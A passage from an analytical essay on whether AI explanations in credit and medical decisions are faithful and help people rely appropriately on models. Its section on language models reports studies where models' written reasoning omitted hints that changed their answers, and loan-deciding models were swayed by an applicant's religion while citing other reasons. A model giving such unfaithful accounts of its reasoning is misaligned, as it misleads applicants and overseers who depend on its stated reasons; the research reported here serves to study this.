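A head of credit risk who chooses a model because she can explain it needs the explanations to be true. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts, when it was her postcode that lowered her score, she may spend two years paying off a loan and then be refused again. An auditor who believed the same explanation would search the debt data for errors and find none. Much of the disagreement between the four views depends on how often explanations are wrong in this way.

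### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. People often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is whether the explanation sounds right to the reader. "Low income" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan to anyone who earns £30,000, even if the model gave income no weight. Asking loan officers whether an explanation makes sense therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, and it may favour explanations that make a strange model look normal.

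Anyone can check an explanation of a scorecard's decision against the scorecard itself. There is no similar way to check an explanation of an opaque model, because explanation methods are needed only when nobody can already list what the model relied on.

Researchers have tried several ways to test whether an explanation is true of the model. They can build artificial data in which they know what matters, but they learn little from it about a bank's real model. They can remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses, but then they are testing a new model instead of the one used to refuse the applicant. They can also rerun the original model with some inputs changed, but they have to choose the new values. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a universally accepted measure of correctness among the limitations that supervisors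 should understand.

### The same refusal with a different leading reason

When the bank compared our applicant with all applicants, whose average predicted risk was 0.20, SHAP gave debt a share of 0.225 and income 0.175. Suppose the bank instead compares her with people it recently lent to, who earn more than the average applicant and owe somewhat more. Their average predicted risk is 0.10. The model predicts a risk of 0.35 with her income and their debts, and 0.30 with her debt and their incomes.

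| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.275 | 0.225 |

Income is now the leading reason, although the model, her file and the formula are the same as before. Both answers are true, since one explains why she is riskier than a typical applicant and the other why she is riskier than a typical borrower. But she can't tell which comparison the bank made from a letter that just lists "Income. Amount of existing debt." The CFPB accepts more than one comparison group, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send her different letters.

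Changing the comparison group can have a much larger effect than this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple example with two inputs in which the change moves almost the entire attribution from one input to the other.

### Methods that disagree

Explanations also vary with the method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

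The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. They checked whether the methods gave the same top factors, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it had 20 inputs instead of seven.

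LIME and SHAP measure different things, so a factor can score high on one and low on the other. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression models, whose weights anyone can read, so their disagreement does not show that a model's workings are unknowable.

How people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they met such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using their favourite method, and about a third had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness or something similar. When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, they often said they picked one because it matched their intuition better. A bank that chose this way would be picking the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

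*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. A bank could then avoid having to choose between conflicting explanations. But the agreement would result from the training, so it would be weak evidence that either explanation was faithful to the model.

### What the impossibility results rule out

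Applicants often want to know how changing something would affect the decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably predict this.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input gets the same share as it would if its own curve were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

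Even when a model has only one input, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change in that input would affect the prediction. Suppose the bank predicts default from income alone, the average prediction is 0.20 and the applicant's is 0.60. Completeness requires income's share to be 0.40, whatever the shape of the curve relating income to risk. In one such model, her predicted risk falls steadily as she earns more. In another, the curve has a small bump just above £30,000, so a rise to £32,000 would increase her predicted risk. The share is 0.40 in both, so she can't tell from it whether a small pay rise would help.

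The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If somebody uses only the attribution to judge whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk, then

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the chance of correctly saying that a rise would help, in the least favourable model where it does. Specificity is the chance of correctly saying that it wouldn't, in the least favourable model where it doesn't. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

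The theorem assumes that the input varies more or less continuously, that the comparison group includes people outside the range of changes the applicant is considering, and that the model comes from a rich family, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. It also describes the worst case, so it does not prove that SHAP misleads people about any particular bank's model.

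Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval, and compared the attributions with how the networks responded when an input changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other simple methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

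As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the inputs and rerunning the model many times. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to catch more than 90% of the cases in which a model reacts to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms. That many runs take little computation for an ordinary credit model. The theorem does little to undermine counterfactual explanations, which already rely on rerunning the model.

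Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are closely correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable when the developer retrains it. In their example, a lender trains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. SHAP can rank income as the most important factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the rest of the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

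Caraker and colleagues suggest that the reasons in a refusal letter could change in the same way. They may be right, but their rankings describe a model's behaviour over many cases, while a letter concerns one applicant. Each ranking may also be true of its own model, in which case the instability comes from having many equally accurate models to choose from, not from a failure of the explanation.

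### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can be useful in cooperative settings, such as skin cancer detection, where the company that makes the software and the doctors who use it both want to know when it goes wrong. Refusing a loan is an adversarial setting, because the bank has to give an explanation that the applicant may use against it. A firm can manipulate its explanations, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

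Even an honest bank can choose among many explanations for a decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German loan data. If one mentions income and another mentions something that might suggest discrimination, a bank that sends only the first has not lied. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner has no basis for calling one reasonable explanation more correct than another.

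They seem right that there is no single reason, but too pessimistic about what an examiner can check. One run of the model shows whether "You would have got the loan on £45,000" is true. Someone still has to choose among the true statements, and the law could take that choice away from the bank. For instance, it could specify the comparison group or let the applicant name a change for the bank to test. The CJEU has not settled who should choose.

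Bordt and colleagues also point out that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanations and would do better to test the decisions directly. That is good advice for a supervisor, but the applicant can't run the model and has only the bank's letter.

### Reasons that language models give

When a language model recommends a refusal and gives its reasons, researchers usually test whether those reasons are faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it.

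In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models that write out their reasoning before answering would acknowledge hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 70% of the time on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. The reasoning acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key in 79% of cases, but a professor's opinion in only 54%. A loan officer's remark in an applicant's file is more like the professor's opinion.

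These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier figure, probably in part because the hints were easier to notice. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method raised the overall average from 70% to 83%. Regulators would be unwise to write any one of these numbers into a rule.

A bank that copied only the model's final answer into its letter and records would also lose most mentions of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87% of the models' written reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

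In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to real lending than exam questions are. They had seven language models decide on up to 2,500 invented loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, and looked for factors that changed the decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their file included a sentence identifying them as members of a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when refusing one and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other. Either explanation would pass as a sensible letter, but in the ISO/IEC terms,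 each gives a justification and may not give the rationale.

All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so current rates may be better or worse.

Some researchers think the hint tests are unfair. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead. A short text cannot list every influence on an answer, and it can mention a hint that the model did not use. This defence is reasonable for written reasoning in general but weaker for a refusal letter, because the applicant needs to know about any factor that reversed the decision.

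*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures whether a model's explanations help someone predict what it will do in similar cases. They did for every model tested. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so a validator who would otherwise have misjudged 30 cases out of 100 would misjudge about 20. These explanations therefore contain information about the model, but a validator who relied on them would still often be wrong.

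*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many tests treat a single answer as conclusive, although a language model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. A bank that adds "explain your reasons" to a model's instructions should therefore test the model again.

### Rationales that somebody can check

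A more direct test is to change the facts behind the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to language models that match patients with clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. The models reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system.

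Some of these failures don't show that the explanation was false. A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, and some patients may have had another disqualifying condition that the model hadn't listed. But a list that leaves out a disqualifying condition would still mislead a patient who acted on it. Telling one of the systems to name everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

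The researchers built an alternative called VERDICT, in which a solver makes the decision instead of the language model. A solver is a program that works out what follows logically from a set of conditions. Suppose a benefits agency used something similar for a payment that requires savings below £10,000 and two years' residence. The language model would turn the rules and the claimant's file into formal conditions, and mark each fact as found in the file, assumed under the agency's policy, or unknown. The solver would then decide whether the claimant qualifies. If she has savings of £12,000, it would refuse her and search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is to bring her savings below £10,000. The language model would then explain the result in plain words.

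The stated reason must be faithful to the solver's decision because the solver produced both. It can still be wrong about the claimant if the language model misread her file. The researchers traced 59 disagreements with the official answers in one set of 363 cases. Ten came from misreading the text, and 31 came from different assumptions about missing information, which a caseworker could at least see and correct.

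This approach needs written rules to translate, so it suits benefits and insurance claims better than lending. A credit model has no such rules, and a bank's nearest equivalent is a scorecard.

Banks that keep an opaque model can still make its explanations steadier. They can fix the comparison group in advance and state it in the letter. They can also retrain the model several times and check whether the order of two factors holds. For this, Caraker and colleagues use

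$$Z=\frac{|\bar\Delta|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference between the two factors' importance, and $s$ is how much that difference varies between models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they treat the order as unsettled. They recommend at least five models for the test, and found that averaging SHAP values over 25 or more reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1%.

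The averaged explanation describes 25 models, but the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. Averaging therefore makes the explanation more stable but somewhat less faithful, unless the bank also averages the models' scores to make its decisions.

### A test for legal notices

The American rules on credit refusals and the CJEU's reading of the GDPR both require reasons that actually played a part in the decision. A supervisor could find out whether an explanation method can supply such reasons.

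The supervisor could draw a random sample of, say, 500 refusals and have someone other than the lender rerun the model. For each refusal, the tester would replace the factors listed in the letter with typical values from a comparison group fixed in advance. If the listed reasons are right, this should close most of the gap between the applicant's score and the cut-off, and replacing the same number of unlisted factors should close less of it. If our applicant's letter had given her length of residence as the reason, and changing it left her predicted risk at 0.60, the letter would fail the test.

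The tester should change the listed factors together as well as separately, because some factors, such as the short credit history and heavy card use in Shanklin and colleagues' example, raise the risk only in combination. The values also need to be realistic, or the test will measure how the model treats cases that wouldn't occur in practice. With a language model, the tester has to repeat each run several times to separate real effects from chance.

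Testing the method on a model with a known answer would also help. The tester could apply it to a scorecard, keeping the points hidden, and check whether it identifies the factors that lowered each applicant's score the most. A method that fails this test should not be used to write letters explaining a neural network's decisions.

Somebody would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 5% of its letters fail, 5,000 people receive a wrong reason. A supporter of readable models would call that intolerable because a scorecard could bring the number close to zero. Someone who cares more about accuracy might accept it if the opaque model wrongly refused far fewer people.

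The studies above can't settle this because they used public datasets, invented applications and synthetic patient records instead of letters from a lender's working model. Checking such letters against an ordinary credit model would take very little computing. The main obstacle is access to the model, which a supervisor can demand but an outside researcher usually can't.

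## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right decisions

Suppose a bank's explanations pass that test, and the chart on the loan officer's screen correctly shows that debt raised the applicant's predicted risk more than any other factor. The officer still has to decide whether to confirm the refusal. If £8,000 of the debt belongs to somebody else, the chart may prompt her to check the credit report. Or it may reassure her that the refusal has a sensible basis, making her more likely to confirm the mistake than if she had seen no chart.

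### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, in this case the officer's belief that the model's recommendations are good. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on whether the recommendations are in fact good. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following good recommendations and overruling bad ones. The three do not always occur together. For example, an officer who distrusts the model may still confirm everything it recommends because she has 32 seconds per file.

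Policy texts often blur the differences between trustworthiness, trust and behaviour. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines describe what makes AI trustworthy, but they also call explicability crucial for building users' trust, which would be a mistake if the system didn't deserve it. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic. That request is about behaviour, and it assumes that clinicians will reject poor reasoning when they see it.

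As Atf and Lewis (2025) recall in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, the American military research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Atf and Lewis would rather have designers work on trustworthiness, which designers can control, than on users' feelings.

Suppose a bank gives its officers 100 old applications for which it knows the right answer, and an AI model is right about 80 of them.

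| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled, out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 74 |

The officers probably trust the model more with explanations, and they make slightly better decisions. But they catch only two of its mistakes, compared with eight without explanations, and the bank would get 80 decisions right by using the model alone. To measure appropriate reliance, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and report the results for them separately.

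### Three experiments that lowered expectations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

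In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-fact version, even though most would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the amount added per bathroom corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new participants did the task with prices closer to the American average.

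A bank therefore can't assume that an officer who can read a scorecard will notice when it is wrong. The experiments are weaker evidence about validators, who study a model for weeks and know the data. Rudin mostly had experts like these in mind when praising readable models for exposing errors.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have looked like an improvement.

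Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but they did no better with explanations than when the AI displayed only its confidence level. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

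*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), is the most relevant of the three for regulators. The researchers asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model was using.

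| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the 73.0% accuracy that clinicians achieved alone. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from nearly three points worse to seven points better, so the study can't rule out a useful effect, but it gives a hospital little basis for relying on one.

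These heat maps accurately showed what the models relied on. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith describe how its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. People can therefore read an accurate explanation of a bad model and still not realize that the model is bad.

### More recent tests on professionals

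The closest thing to a test on loan officers comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. Some of the cases were real financial transactions and others came from public datasets, including two on credit. Reviewers saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of a Shapley explanation.

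None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Three versions raised by 50% to 60% the odds that a reviewer would report greater confidence. An officer who is more confident but no more accurate is probably less likely to ask a colleague or open the credit report. Explanations that scored better on standard measures of quality, including faithfulness, were not the ones that reviewers found clearer.

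Results from medicine are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, at low risk of bias.

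Explanations have also clearly helped in some studies. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments in which experts used heat maps to inspect images. Factory workers looking for defects in electronic products scored 7.7 percentage points higher than colleagues who saw only the AI's predictions, and radiologists looking for lung lesions scored 4.7 points higher. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study of clinicians that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct and found that explanations improved performance overall. Clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of the review's 57 studies.

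Other favourable results are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so a participant who agreed with all of it would have got a perfect score.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants got right.

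| What came with the answer | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. With sources, people relied on the model more appropriately, agreeing with it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

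The averages depend on how often the model is right. Most banks would not use a model that was wrong half the time. If the model were right 95% of the time and people reacted the same way, people given explanations would get about 75% of questions right and people given sources about 71%. Explanations would look better only because they encourage agreement. As models improve, persuasive explanations will tend to score better on tests that measure only overall accuracy, even if nobody catches the few remaining mistakes.

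Explaining decisions through conversation may not help either. In the *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) experiment, participants first judged from 11 facts whether a loan applicant was creditworthy. They could then question an assistant about the AI's advice, such as how its prediction would change if a fact were different. They understood the system better and trusted it more than people who had the same information on a dashboard. But both groups relied on the system too much, and a more fluent assistant based on a language model made this worse.

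### The pooled evidence

Results from single experiments vary with the task and the participants, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of 44 studies that also found no significant gain from adding explanations to an AI's output.

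Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review is least useful when a bank's model outperforms its officers, which is also when the bank has the best reason to adopt the model.

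In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger analysis, covering only generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and they plan to keep updating the results. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

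This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation had larger gains over people working alone. This is evidence in favour of explanations, and the 2024 null result should no longer be treated as settling the question. But the researchers call the comparison exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also report the link only for the gain over people working alone, which could rise simply because people agree more often with an AI that performs better than they do.

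Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of trust, rather than performance, and found a correlation of 0.19 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that people trusted the systems that deserved it, so this figure is of little use to policymakers who want justified trust.

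### What people say they want

People say they strongly favour explanations. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults for a 2023 report, and only 10% thought an accurate AI decision was more important than an explanation.

People seem to answer differently when they have time to think about a particular case. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, who heard from experts before deliberating. Jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the medical scenarios, on strokes and kidney transplants, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. This broadly fits the earlier argument that explanations matter more for allocating something scarce than for diagnosis, except that jurors also preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, where organs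 are scarce.

Patients may also care about how their doctors discuss AI with them. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 58% of the Americans who recalled discussing AI-derived information with their doctor said the doctor had reacted positively or collaboratively. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and about two thirds were men, so the figure may not hold for patients generally.

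What people say they value often has little effect on what they do. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project whose tool showed residents the carbon footprint of their travel. Residents appreciated detailed explanations of the data and calculations, but the explanations hardly affected whether they planned to use the tool. They trusted it mostly because researchers, not a company, had made it. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the readable two-fact model than in the opaque one, yet they relied on both equally. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, although people in an earlier part of the study had sought sources out.

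Professionals responded similarly in a survey described in the medical imaging review, where 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. The neurosurgeons' results suggest that a hospital shouldn't treat such ratings as evidence of better diagnoses. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. A doctor who already likes the system may accept a recommendation that a sceptical colleague would reject, regardless of the explanation.

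### Why explanations fail to expose mistakes

One possible reason is information overload: Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw all the weights had paid less attention to the apartment itself. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A loan officer studying a chart of twenty factors could similarly overlook a date of birth that doesn't match.

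People may also take an explanation as a sign of competence, whether or not the answer is right. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta, an AI system, justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Its explanations scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants would probably have asked a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer had neither sources nor an explanation, but only 28% of the time when it had an explanation.

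The third possible reason is that checking takes time. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and it takes five minutes to check a file properly. An officer who checks every file then spends an average of 100 minutes for each mistake she finds, and most officers would sensibly stop checking. An explanation changes this only if it makes checking quicker. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easier to check.

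In Kim and colleagues' study, too, participants who clicked on a source took longer, at 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. When the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Part of that difference may reflect who chose to click.

These mechanisms suggest different remedies. A shorter chart would help with overload but not with misplaced respect for explanations. Telling officers that explanations can mislead might reduce that respect, but it wouldn't give them more time.

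### When explanations help

Explanations seem most useful when they point to something people can check. A factory worker can inspect a solder joint that the system highlights, but a loan officer can't tell from a chart showing that debt counted heavily whether the debt is real. The bank could link the chart's debt bar to the credit agency's entry and show the applicant's date of birth next to the borrower's, so the officer could check whether they match.

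Showing people similar cases may help them more than listing factors. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people classified either rows of personal data or short texts with an AI's help. Examples of similar cases improved their performance, while highlighting the important inputs did not. A bank could tell the officer about two past borrowers who resembled the applicant, including whether they repaid. She might then notice that the applicant differs from them in a relevant way.

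Visible contradictions in an explanation also help people reject wrong answers. Some of Theta's explanations contained them. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. A firm that edits a language model's explanations to make them read smoothly could therefore remove a useful warning.

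Some explanations contain useful information that people don't fully use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. It estimated that using them perfectly could have raised accuracy by about 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, compared with having only the AI's prediction. Training might help people achieve more of this improvement.

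Another idea is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Participants in the third apartment experiment did this, and those who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. However, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of withholding advice until people had looked at the faces themselves, and none significantly improved overall performance. People who had to ask for the advice followed it more often, even when it was wrong, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

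Another option is to tell people how well they are doing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counts ten studies that did this. Loan officers get almost no useful feedback, because defaults can take years to appear and wrong refusals stay hidden. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

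A bank could also divide the work, with the officer verifying the facts in the file and the model making the prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory too.

### A trial that could settle the matter

None of these experiments followed loan officers or benefits caseworkers through months of ordinary work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that controlled studies like theirs can't measure how people learn and adapt. An officer may read the charts carefully at first and later ignore them. The Swedish mammography trial shows that a large trial in normal practice is possible, but it did not test explanations separately.

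A bank could randomly assign its officers to see the model's recommendation alone, with the model's confidence, with an explanation, or with an explanation that links to the underlying records. A fifth group could get a meaningless explanation, to test whether people respond to the content or merely to its presence. Researchers did something similar in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, shuffling the contents of explanations for ten insulin cases without telling the clinicians.

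The bank also has to know which recommendations are wrong. It could plant known errors in copies of real files, such as a debt with the wrong date of birth, and make sure no letters go out based on them. A benefits agency could have senior caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the model's output. Deciding cases again would work better for benefits than for lending, because written rules usually settle whether someone qualifies for benefits.

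The bank would mainly measure how often officers follow correct recommendations and overrule wrong ones. If officers normally overrule 40% of wrong recommendations, the bank would need about 390 wrong ones in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, that means about 7,800 files per group, and more in practice because each officer's decisions are similar to one another. A large lender receives that many applications in weeks, but the trial should run longer to see whether the effect fades.

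A second trial could test the letters by randomly sending refused applicants a list of reasons, a counterfactual, or the reasons along with the data behind them. The bank could later check every file for errors. Applicants with an error in their file should contest the refusal, and the others should mostly be able to accept it or see what to change. If a clearer letter reduced complaints equally in both groups, it would have made people trust the bank more without helping them trust the right decisions.

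## Whether explanations reveal bias and unexpected behaviour

An applicant who receives a clear and accurate letter learns only about her own case. She can't tell from it whether the bank refuses women, or people from her part of town, more often than it should. Policymakers expect explanations to help with this too, by letting someone see what drives the model, notice a problem and fix it. But the explanation may leave out the problem, the reader may not notice it, and the obvious fix may not work.

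### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A method that produced human-readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.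 A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that was lowering their risk.

The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, and the project decided not to use them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem but worried about similar problems they couldn't see. If pregnant women, like asthma patients, got more intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous.

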